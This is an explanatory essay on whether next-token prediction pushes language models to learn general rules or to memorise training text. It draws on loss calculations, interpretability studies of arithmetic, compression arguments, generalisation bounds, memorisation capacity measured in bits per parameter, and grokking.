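# Does next-token prediction make language models generalise rather than memorise?

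## What is the difference between a memorised and a general mapping from context to next token?

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models, which are first trained on this one task using an enormous quantity of text. A common argument is that no network could do the task well across such varied text just by storing its training text, so training must push it towards rules that also work on new text. Yet the same models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. To judge the argument, we need to know what the training measures and what would count as storing text or learning a rule.

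### The task and its penalty

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is the sequence of tokens before the one the model must predict. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example context "So long and thanks for". A model with a toy vocabulary assigns a probability of .44 to "all" as the next token, .33 to "the", .15 to "your" and .08 to "that". It computes these probabilities from its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and it uses the same ones to make its prediction for every context.

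Pretraining sets a model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a parlour game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the right answer after each mistake. In the machine version, each correction also adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable in that context. The model then continues from the true text, regardless of what it predicted. The result, before any training to follow instructions or hold a conversation, is called a base model.

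The penalty that drives the corrections is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over tokens. Suppose the text continues "all the". The model gave "all" a probability of .44, so the penalty is 1.18 bits, using logarithms to base 2. With "all" now in the context, it gives "the" a probability of .77, for a penalty of 0.38 bits. The average over the two tokens is 0.78 bits. If the first word had been "that", which had a probability of .08, the penalty for it would have been 3.64 bits. When the model gives the right token a probability of 1, the penalty is zero.

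The loss does not depend on how the network arrived at its probabilities. Suppose the text is the title of Douglas Adams's novel "So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish". A network that had stored the title and one that had only learned which words tend to follow "all" would incur the same loss on "the" if both gave it a probability of .77.

### A table and a rule

One way to continue "36 + 59 =" is to look up the answer in a table. A table of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries and answers all of them correctly, but it has no entry for 136 + 59. Another way is to use the procedure taught in school, which is to add the units, write the 5 of 15, carry the 1 and add the tens. This works for numbers of any length. The table is a memorising solution, one that stores particular items and fails on items it did not store. The procedure is a generalising solution because it uses a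 structure that all the items share.

A memorised mapping and a general one can give the same answers on the sums used in training, so an experimenter has to test on sums that were held back. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) trained a small network on a random three quarters of all 16,384 sums of two seven-digit binary numbers and kept the other 4,096 for testing. A control used the same inputs with randomly generated answers. The control has no rule to find, so a network can fit its training items only by storing them, and it should do no better than chance on the rest.

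Real models rarely fit either category exactly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four pretrained language models on short arithmetic prompts and found that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a stored list of sums or a single procedure. Each heuristic is carried out by individual units in the network that respond to a simple numerical pattern and make certain answers a little more probable. For 226 − 68, one such unit makes all answers between 150 and 180 more probable. No single unit determines the answer, but the model produces 158 because enough units raise its probability. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 units per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to compute it.

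Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, handles 36 + 59 in a related way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. The second pathway is a memorised table of one-digit sums, which the addition procedure taught in school also needs. A general method can therefore have a small memorised table as one of its parts. The table's entry for 6 + 9 was also active in text that does not look like addition, such as a citation in which the journal's volume number and founding year determine the year of publication.

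Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes another case of reuse. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the Meta model above, works out "six months after August" by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting back to February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general addition mechanism in this model can be trusted on sums it has not seen, as long as the mechanism keeps controlling the output. This fits poorly with the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Both accounts hold that the model does not retrieve whole sums, but they differ on how unified its method of addition is. The difference matters for generalisation, because a set of rules that each cover some of the numbers up to 1,000 gives no particular reason to expect success on longer ones.

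### Four things called memorisation

Dankers (2025), in *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, counts at least four uses of the word "memorisation" in research, some about whole training sets and others about single examples. A slightly different division is more useful for this question.

Memorisation in the plainest sense is verbatim, meaning that the model can reproduce a long stretch of training text word for word. The usual test, which *FictionalQA* (2025) follows, is to give the model the first part of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest exactly. One stricter version, listed in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), counts a string as memorised only if it occurs in no more than a fixed number of training examples, which rules out slogans and licence texts that appear on thousands of pages.

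A model can also hold information about a particular training item without being able to recite it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, call this unintended memorisation. They define it as the information a model holds about its training items beyond what knowledge of the general source would give, and measure it in bits. An older measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares models trained with and without an item. As *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it, one trains many models on random subsets of the data, then subtracts the average accuracy on the item of models that did not see it from that of models that did. Models that never saw the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2" will probably complete it anyway, so the difference is close to zero. For a private telephone number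 it could be close to one. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a still stricter measure, which counts only recall beyond the best that learning the language could achieve for that string.

No rule of English yields the author of *A Room of One's Own*, so a model that answers "Virginia Woolf" must have stored something, but it need not have stored any sentence. *FictionalQA* reports that models very often learn facts without verbatim memorisation of the documents that contain them. Predicting well involves storing facts in this way, and idioms too. Dankers gives the example of "grandpa kicked the bucket", which a translator into Dutch must render as "grandpa died". The translation models in her experiments often translated idioms word for word instead, because they applied the general rule for combining words where they needed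 to have memorised the idiom's meaning.

Finally, people call it memorisation when a model relies on a familiar pattern where it does not apply. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he", which may learn to attach male pronouns to professors in general. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, running without its assistant format, the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with pickleball. The model had no information about such a person, but it had good grounds to predict that the name of a sport comes next. This is close to the opposite of storing an item, because the pattern covers many items and the error comes from applying it too widely.

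### Why a correct answer settles little

A correct continuation alone does not show how a model produced it. Morris and colleagues point to a training example that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that reproduces those digits may have stored or computed them. Even long verbatim output does not prove that a model stored the text. *Reason to Rote* (2025) cites an experiment in which models produced, word for word, texts that were not in their training data.

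A model can use both routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that it used both a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and a direct shortcut. To test the two-step route, they replaced the internal activity representing Texas with the activity representing California, and the output changed to Sacramento. The model's own account of its method would have been a poor guide. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but the researchers found that it had used a different method.

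Behavioural evidence of the difference usually comes from changing the question. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports the hypothesis that memorised content is sensitive to small changes in the input, while generalised knowledge is robust to them. This is a reasonable first test, but a model that over-applies a pattern, such as assuming that a professor is male, may give the same wrong answer however the question is reworded.

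Researchers can also test whether a model's internal activations encode a given feature by training a linear probe, a linear function that predicts the feature from the activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to predict the answer to an arithmetic prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the probes were accurate only at the last position and only from the 16th layer on. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but does not by itself show that the model uses it.

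### New text, and text of a new kind

"Works on new items" also has two meanings. The weaker one is that the mapping works on new text from the same source, such as the 4,096 held-out sums, which came from the same shuffled list as the training sums. The stronger one is that it works out of distribution, on text from a different source or from a region that training did not cover.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) shows how much a memorised mapping can differ from a general one. Models tested on addition were near-perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers, though the rule for adding is the same at every length. Six remedies from the literature, including changes to the training data and to how the model represents numbers, increased the length at which accuracy collapsed, some of them considerably,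 but none prevented the collapse.

They connect the result to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. "Quus" is an operation that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers fit "plus" and "quus" equally well, so those answers can't establish that 68 + 57 should be 125 rather than 5. A held-out test that uses only numbers below 57 can't distinguish the two operations either, because a network that had learned "quus" would get every answer right.

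Applied strictly, the argument is too demanding to be a practical test, because no finite set of correct answers could meet it, even if they came from a person. The collapse also has causes other than the absence of a rule, since Barman and colleagues note that success on longer numbers depends strongly on how the model encodes positions and how the data are formatted. Still, the argument shows why anyone who claims that a model has learned a general solution should state the range over which someone has checked it.

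A prompt can contain a new task even when its text is ordinary. In-context learning means that a model works out a task from examples in its context, with no change to its weights. For example, a prompt might contain two questions with their answers, followed by a third question. Jurafsky and Martin add that examples with wrong answers can still improve performance, so a gain from examples does not prove that the model worked out the task from them.

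### Three readings of the claim

The claim that next-token prediction makes models generalise can mean three things of very different strength.

The weakest version of the claim that next-token prediction makes models generalise is that, when a stored table and a rule would both fit the training text, training is more likely to produce the rule. A model that memorises does not refute this, because other pressures can outweigh the one towards general solutions. Testing the claim requires comparing the two solutions to see whether the rule lowers the loss further or takes up less of the network.

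On a second reading, the claim is that next-token prediction produces general solutions under certain conditions. The claim has to state those conditions, such as how much text there is for the size of the network or how many different tasks the text contains, and it is false if they hold and the network does not generalise. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) makes roughly this kind of claim. It concludes that the demand to predict continuations accurately "can in fact drive" a network to form something that works like a computation procedure. Its evidence is that, during training, the correct digit became easier to separate from other tokens in the network's internal activity. This supports the conclusion that prediction can have this effect in the model studied, but it does not show which features of the training were needed.

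The strongest version of the claim is that any network that predicts the next token well enough must have learned general solutions. A single well-trained network that predicts its text by memorising it would refute this. The claim is already too broad, because some text follows no rule, like the random answers in the addition control, and a network can lower its training loss on such text only by memorising it. A defensible version must be limited to text that follows a rule, and must specify whether "predicts well" refers to the training text, new text from the same source, or text from outside that source.

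## Why would predicting text favour a general rule over a lookup table?

English verbs agree with their subjects, so "the keys to the cabinet" continues with "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A model could get this right by storing the phrase and its continuation. It could also learn to find the subject and match the verb to it, which would work just as well for the keys to a drawer or a shed. The argument that training favours the rule has four steps: long contexts rarely repeat, the model sees most text only once, the same weights serve every context, and those weights have to handle many tasks.

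### Long contexts rarely repeat

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different contexts of ten tokens. A large training run uses about 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13), so it can contain fewer than one in 10^33 of those contexts. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because almost all of the possible sequences are gibberish and people often repeat idioms, greetings and legal formulas. But each added token multiplies the number of possible contexts by 50,000, so they soon outnumber the tokens in any corpus. If every sequence were equally common, 15 trillion tokens would contain each pair of tokens about 6,000 times, but each triple only 0.12 times on average.

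A table can fall back on a shorter context when it has no entry for the longer one. The n-gram models that came before neural networks did this, using counts of which word followed each short run of words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares neural models with such counts, for runs of up to five words.

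Short contexts leave out information that can help predict the next word. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) gives the example of a story that breaks off at "and ordered a", after the narrator has gone to a bar and met some old friends. Someone who remembers the bar expects "beer" or "cocktail", but the last few words alone could as easily lead to "three-course menu". A lookup table therefore involves a trade-off between contexts short enough to recur and contexts long enough to predict from. A rule can use the one noun that matters in a long context, even if the rest of the sentence is new.

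This is a good argument against exact lookup, but we can't infer from it which rule the model will learn. The rule "match the verb to the nearest noun" also works on new sentences, but it produces "the keys to the cabinet is" instead of "the keys to the cabinet are".

### The model predicts each text before learning from it

In a single pass through the training text, the model predicts each batch before its weights are adjusted to fit that batch. The adjustment can reduce the penalty for prediction errors only on later batches, so storing a passage helps only if that passage, or something close to it, appears again.

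Predicting text is linked to compressing it, because a good code spends about as many bits on a token as the model's cross-entropy penalty for that token. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the whole training corpus to a receiver who has an identical untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first batch using the untrained network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their networks on that batch, so the networks stay identical, and the sender encodes the next batch using the updated probabilities. By the end, the receiver has the corpus and a trained network, although the sender never transmitted any weights. The message length is the sum of the penalties, each measured before the network trained on that text. Statisticians call this prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential".

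The message gets shorter only when something learned from earlier text helps with later text. If a sentence takes 40 bits to encode the first time, storing it saves at most 40 bits each time it recurs, and nothing if it never does. A rule that saves half a bit on each of a million later verbs saves 500,000 bits. Storage can still be worthwhile for text that recurs often, such as a software licence.

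What a model learns by predicting text can also help it compress other kinds of data. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry et al., 2024) cites an experiment in which Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size. That figure excludes the size of the model, which the receiver would also need, so it is not a prequential code length.

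Compression is an imperfect description of training, because each update reduces the loss only on the batch the model has just seen, not on text still to come. But in a single pass where every batch is a fresh random sample, the average update is guaranteed to follow the slope of the loss on the source as a whole. The effects of regularities that hold across batches add up, and those of accidents in particular batches tend to cancel out. The guarantee fails when training repeats the same text, because the updates then follow the loss on those particular texts.

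### One update changes many predictions

In a lookup table, changing the entry for "the keys to the cabinet" has no effect on the entry for "the keys to the drawer". In a network, the same weights compute both predictions, so an update made for one phrase usually changes the prediction for the other.

The last step of a typical language model shows how this works. The network turns a context c into a list of numbers, h(c). It scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of h(c) with a list of numbers that belongs to that token, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher score gives a higher probability. Suppose the right token is "are" and the model gave it probability p. A training step of size η then adds η(1 − p)h(c) to the list for "are". In some other context c′, this changes the score of "are" by

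η(1 − p) × h(c)·h(c′)

If the network represents the two contexts by similar lists, the last factor is large and most of the change carries over. If the lists are at right angles, it is zero and nothing carries over. A lookup table is the extreme case in which every context is at right angles to every other. (The formula covers only the change to the list for "are". The same step also adjusts the weights that compute h.)

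Sharing weights can also do harm. "The key to the cabinet" is similar to "the keys to the cabinet", so an update that makes "are" more probable after the plural phrase may also make it more probable after the singular one. Updates from later examples will counteract this, and a lasting solution is to represent singular and plural subjects differently. A network with enough capacity could instead distinguish the two phrases individually and store a continuation for each. Shared weights make some generalisation almost automatic, but whether it is the right one depends on which contexts the network represents as similar.

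### One representation for many tasks

Predicting the next token of a recipe takes different knowledge from predicting the next token of a proof, and one network has to do both. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that this variety favours general solutions. A representation here is the way a network turns its inputs into lists of numbers. The paper's "Multitask Scaling Hypothesis" is that fewer representations are competent at many tasks than at a few, because each new task or item of data adds a constraint. The paper argues that the representations that satisfy all the constraints also generalise better.

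The PhD thesis *Learning Internal Representations* (2019) shows mathematically that a learner needs fewer examples of each task if it learns one representation for many related tasks, because examples from every task help it find that representation.

That the set shrinks follows almost by logic alone, because an extra requirement can't enlarge the set of things that meet it. The claim about generalising doesn't follow. A table that lists the right answer to every training example of every task is competent at all of them, so it stays in the set however many tasks we add. Huh and colleagues give two other reasons to exclude it. They argue that with more data, doing well on the sample comes closer to doing well on the source, and that deep networks are biased towards simple fits, more strongly as they get larger. They accept that fitting the same training data doesn't by itself give two models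 the same internal representations.

If the multitask argument is right, networks that are good at many tasks should represent things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks were more alike. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely. The researchers measured similarity by checking whether two models place the same items near each other, for instance whether the pictures nearest to a given picture in a vision model match the captions nearest to its caption in a language model. The score between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that counts as strong agreement.

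Other researchers have since disputed how much of this convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that bigger models can score higher because longer lists of numbers agree more by chance on many measures, and because deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores obtained after shuffling which items belonged together. Measures of overall structure then largely stopped rising with model size, while agreement about which items are neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for picking the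 best pair of layers can itself remove the trend, so whether the overall structure converges remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more troubling for our purposes. It found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were similar mainly in how they processed the input, and that the similarity was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, so part of the similarity comes from the shared architecture. Two models can evidently represent a problem in the same way even if neither has a general method for solving it.

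A controlled experiment gives the multitask argument better support. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks by next-token prediction on questions about 5,075 real cities. The networks saw code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three, but never the coordinates. Networks trained on different single tasks developed different internal maps. When each network was trained on two or three tasks, the maps were much more alike, even between networks with no task in common, reaching about 0.85 on a similarity scale that runs to 1. Networks could not learn one task, deciding whether two line segments cross, on its own, but they learned it when it was combined with any other task.

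Yet the single-task networks did about as well at their own tasks, so a high score didn't require the common representation. Park then took a network trained on all seven tasks and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After further training on angle questions about these cities, the network could use them in the other tasks too, but after training on distance questions it could use them only for distances. In mixed training, some tasks interfered with fitting the new cities into the map.

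Park's experiment is also a favourable case because all of its tasks depend on the same coordinates. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that representations can converge as long as the tasks together span the data's underlying structure. Park's design ensures something like this, but for ordinary text it is a further assumption.

### What the right rule is worth

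The loss favours the true agreement rule over "match the nearest noun" even when the shortcut is usually right. Suppose the shortcut gives the right form of the verb 90% of the time. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right, will give the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9 if it relies on the shortcut. Its loss is 0.15 bits when the shortcut works and 3.32 bits when it fails, for an average of 0.47 bits per verb. A model that always identifies the subject has no loss on the choice between singular and plural.

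| How often the shortcut is right | Loss when it is right (bits) | Loss when it is wrong (bits) | Average loss per verb (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 9.97 | 0.01 |

The pressure towards the true rule shrinks as the shortcut improves. Each failure adds more to the loss, but failures become rare faster than the loss from each one grows. The training loss also averages over all tokens. If one token in ten were a verb of this kind, a shortcut that was right 99% of the time would add only 0.008 bits per token, and almost anything else the network could learn might reduce the loss more.

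The nearest-noun shortcut is itself a general pattern. It works in new contexts, and an update for one sentence can strengthen it in many others. Novelty, single-pass training and shared weights therefore favour the shortcut over a lookup table, but they do little to favour the true rule over the shortcut. The true rule's advantage over the shortcut depends on how often the two lead to different predictions in the training text, so it would be greater in text full of long, complicated subjects.

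Over a trillion verbs, saving 0.08 bits per verb adds up to 80 billion bits, or 10 gigabytes, which is far more than it takes to write down the agreement rule. On the compression view, the rule is therefore well worth having. But gradient training makes small local changes to the weights, and we can't infer from this calculation that it will find the rule, or how long it would take.

### A memoriser can also minimise the training loss

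So far the argument has mostly concerned the loss on fresh text. When a model is trained repeatedly on the same finite training set, the loss favours memorisation. Kong and colleagues note that "Yesterday, the weather was" might continue with "nice" or "bad". If the two are equally likely, a perfect model of the language gives each a probability of one half, and its loss is 1 bit whichever occurs. Now suppose the passage, including everything before it in the document, occurs once in the training set and continues with "nice". A model that has memorised it gives "nice" a probability of 1, so its loss is zero.

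The memoriser therefore gets a lower training loss than the perfect model of the language. The two would tie on text with only one possible continuation. Reizinger and colleagues write that many different networks can reach the minimum training loss, and only some of them predict new text well. They add that training typically finds networks that do generalise. The training loss alone can't explain this, so the explanation has to involve fresh data, limited capacity or a bias in the network and its training procedure.

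### What the generalisation bounds prove

A generalisation bound is a theorem that proves a limit on how badly a trained model can do on new data from the same source. Such theorems need assumptions about the source, and Kong and colleagues show how much those assumptions matter. In their model of text, each document has its own hidden function that determines the probability of the next token from the last few tokens. If these functions can be anything at all, no method can approach the right probabilities at a faster rate than an n-gram counter. Even a large collection of other documents doesn't help, because their functions are different. Counting is too slow to be practical, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single document would need 2.5 billion tokens for each possible pair to occur once on average.

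They then assume that one part of the function captures short-range regularities of language and is the same in every document, while another part depends on the document's context, such as friends meeting in a bar. They also assume that both parts are smooth, so that similar contexts get similar predictions. For example, "I am very glad to" and "I feel really happy to" should continue in much the same way.

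Under these assumptions, they prove that a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, can do much better. If training finds the best fit to n documents, each of length T, the expected loss on a new document exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

W/n + n^(−a) + T^(−b) + W^(−c)

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where W is the size of the vocabulary. The first two terms are the cost of learning word representations and the shared part of the language, and they shrink as the number of documents grows. The third is the cost of working out the document's own context from its text, so it shrinks as documents get longer. The last arises because a vocabulary is a finite set of words, and it is usually small.

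The exponents depend on how smooth the functions are and how much input they take. For the shared part, a = 2β/(2β + mr), where β measures smoothness, m is the number of dimensions used to represent each word and r is the number of previous words that matter. If β = 1 and mr = 10, a is 1/6, so halving the term with this exponent takes 64 times as many documents.

The theorem shows that a transformer can exploit common structure if the text has it, but not that real text does. Its other assumptions are also idealised. The training task is to predict only the last token of each document, and the functions are bounded in a way that rules out the near-zero probabilities that most words have in real language. Kong and colleagues say that the model is not intended for generating text.

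Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, ask a different question, namely how far the test loss can exceed the training loss. They assume independent sequences in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. They also assume that the model's scores stay within some limit B. They prove that the expected gap is at most

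(2B(1 + 2ρ) + log d) × √(τI/(2NT))

Here ρ is the context length, d is the vocabulary size, N is the number of training sequences, and T is the number of tokens in each. τ reflects how slowly the influence of earlier tokens fades, and I is the amount of information the trained weights contain about the training data. The guarantee is therefore better when the weights contain less of this information. Longer contexts weaken the guarantee because each token then affects more predictions.

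This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that longer contexts widen the gap. To test this, Kavian and colleagues trained transformers on part of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with contexts of 2 to 128 tokens. Longer contexts reduced both the training loss and the test loss, though the improvement in test loss eventually levelled off. The training loss fell further, so the gap grew.

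A similar pattern appeared in hourly temperature readings from electrical equipment. The test loss fell from about 0.82 with two previous readings to 0.73 with 32, and then rose slightly. The gap grew from about 0.07 to about 0.17.

These results complicate the argument from novelty. A longer context gives a general rule more information to use, but it also identifies a training item more precisely, which helps a network that stores items. This is a plausible explanation of the widening gap, but the experiments measured only the losses, not what the networks had stored.

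### Equal test loss, different behaviour

Reizinger and colleagues show that even perfect prediction of new text from the training source does not determine how a model behaves on other text. They trained transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training or test data, and the loss does not depend on how a model continues it. A model could still obey the first rule by adding two b's.

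The trained transformers matched the counts for 43.7% of such prompts on average over 20 runs, compared with none before training. Reizinger and colleagues also trained two versions with extra data, one designed to encourage this behaviour and one to discourage it. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they matched the counts. The researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, which are tendencies of the network and its training procedure to arrive at some solutions rather than others.

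In real text, hardly any prompt is strictly impossible. For this case they prove a related result about in-context learning, using an idealised source for which a perfect predictor would have that ability. However small a difference in loss we tolerate, some predictor whose loss is within that difference of the perfect predictor's gets the answer wrong after a long enough prompt of this kind. They construct it by changing only the predictions after a few such prompts. These long prompts are so rare in the source that the errors barely affect the average loss, as in the agreement example.

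The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would produce one. Ordinary language models do learn from examples in their prompts. But since a model could have almost the same loss without this ability, a low loss can't fully explain why they have it.

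## Does a model generalise only when it runs out of room to memorise?

The training loss alone can't explain why networks generalise, but limited space might. Once the training text no longer fits into a network's fixed number of parameters, the network can lower the loss further only by using patterns that many texts share. If this were the whole explanation, a network would memorise until it ran out of room and only then generalise.

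### Measuring storage in bits

Morris and colleagues measure what a network has stored as a difference between two code lengths. Suppose a reference model, which knows the language in general, needs 40 bits to encode a sentence, and the trained network needs only 12. A sender who has both models can use whichever is better for that sentence. The network then saves 28 bits, and those 28 bits are its unintended memorisation of the sentence. If the network had needed 45 bits, the sender would have used the reference model, and the unintended memorisation would be zero. The code length of a text is −log₂ of the probability that a model gives it, so the formula for a text x is

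−log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max(p_ref(x), p_net(x))

Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can store by using random data, which offers nothing to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on sets of increasing size. The networks stored the small sets completely, but on larger sets the amount stored stopped rising. One network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 sequences.

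This maximum, the network's capacity, grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues estimate it at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of this family. The average over 16 network shapes was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 bits with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%. These are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

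An earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, which used invented facts, gave a lower estimate of about 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4. The estimate also depends on how often a network sees each item in training. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li's networks reached 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. Morris and colleagues found a similar effect with random sequences. On a set of 8 million, which allowed about 250 passes over each sequence, a network stored only a little over half of what it stored from smaller sets.

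*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) reports a case in which a larger model stored less than a smaller one, when both were language models trained on graphs written as sequences. The smaller model trained on 128 tokens per parameter and scored 0.32 for exact recall of its training graphs. The larger model had 3.4 times as many parameters but trained on only 9 tokens per parameter, and it scored 0.20. The paper concludes that the number of updates limited recall, not the number of parameters. Capacity is therefore a limit that a network approaches after much repetition, and a network that sees most of its text only once may stay well below it.

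### When the text no longer fits

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token pieces of web text, after removing duplicates. They used as a reference a larger model trained on much more of the same text, so that they could separate stored pieces from general knowledge of the language.

As the training set grew, unintended memorisation first rose, because there was more to store, and then fell. The loss on unseen text rose as the training set approached the network's capacity and fell quickly once the set exceeded it, at about the same point that memorisation began to fall. In these small networks, the loss began to fall at around 100,000 pieces, depending on the number of parameters. Researchers call this pattern double descent because, in its full form, the loss falls, rises and then falls again.

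The networks also recited less when trained on more data. Given the first 32 tokens, a network trained on a very small set could complete every training piece exactly. After training on a large set, it completed training pieces hardly more often than unseen ones. The remaining successes therefore came from text that was easy to predict.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the test loss improves because a network that can't store items individually has to share information between them to save capacity, and shared information also helps with new text. The turning point came later in larger networks, which supports this theory. If the improvement came only from having more examples of each pattern, there would be no obvious reason for network size to affect when it starts.

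The fall in unintended memorisation is weaker evidence than the fall in test loss, because part of it comes from how memorisation is measured. As the training set grows, the small network does worse than the larger reference model on more and more pieces of it, and the measure counts each of those pieces as zero memorisation. The network may still hold some information about them that the measure misses.

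### How large a table can a network hold?

If a network stores 3.6 bits per parameter, we can work out how large it would have to be to store a table of sums. There are a million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and their sums range from 0 to 1,998, so each sum takes about 11 bits.

| Numbers below | Pairs | Bits per answer | Bits in the table | Parameters needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
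| 1,000 | 1 million | 11.0 | 11 million | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 14.3 | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 17.6 | 176 billion | 49 billion |

A table that listed 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one entry would need about half as much storage. The rule taught in school is far shorter. At each position it adds two digits and a possible carry, which makes 200 cases with 20 possible results. Storing these cases takes less than 900 bits, however long the numbers are, though a network also needs parameters to line up the digits and pass on the carry. A network of a few million parameters could store every sum of two numbers below 1,000, but even a fairly large language model would have no room for the table of sums for numbers below 100,000.

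A language model's training text is much larger than any of these tables. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about 0.002 bits per training token. A token to which a good model gives a probability of one quarter takes 2 bits to encode, about a thousand times as much, so the model can't have stored its whole corpus.

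The model could still have stored parts of the corpus completely, because its capacity may be divided unevenly. If a page of 1,000 tokens takes 2,000 bits to store, 28.8 billion bits can hold 14 million pages word for word, about a tenth of a percent of the corpus, with no room left for anything else. A model that used only a hundredth of its capacity this way could still reproduce 140,000 pages. Text that recurs often in the corpus is the most likely to be among them.

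If a network holds almost nothing about most of its training text, its loss on a typical piece should not reveal whether that piece was in the training set. Morris and colleagues also checked this with a standard test, which guesses that a piece was in the training set if the loss on it is below some cutoff. A score of 0.5 means random guessing. They fitted a formula to the test's scores on small networks and used it to choose training sets for two larger ones. When one with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on 171 million pieces, the formula predicted a score of 0.55 and the test scored 0.546. The formula was less accurate in the middle of the scale, where it predicted 0.75 and the two networks gave 0.71 and 0.66. It predicts 0.5 on an average piece for models with at least 100 training tokens per parameter, which Morris and colleagues say includes all contemporary language models.

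### Generalising with room to spare

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) showed in *Grokking* that a network can generalise when it has far more room than it needs. They trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 is 3, and a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so a network could learn how the numbers are related only from the equations.

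For division, they trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. The network answered nearly all of the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half it showed very little improvement until about 100,000 steps, but it was close to perfect by about a million. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking. (Morris and colleagues use the same word for the generalisation that begins when a training set outgrows a network. In the division experiment the training set never changed.)

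The answers to the 4,656 training equations amount to about 31,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could have stored more than 40 sets of answers that size. It had evidently fitted the training equations and then found a method that worked on equations outside the training set, so lack of room can't have been the reason it generalised.

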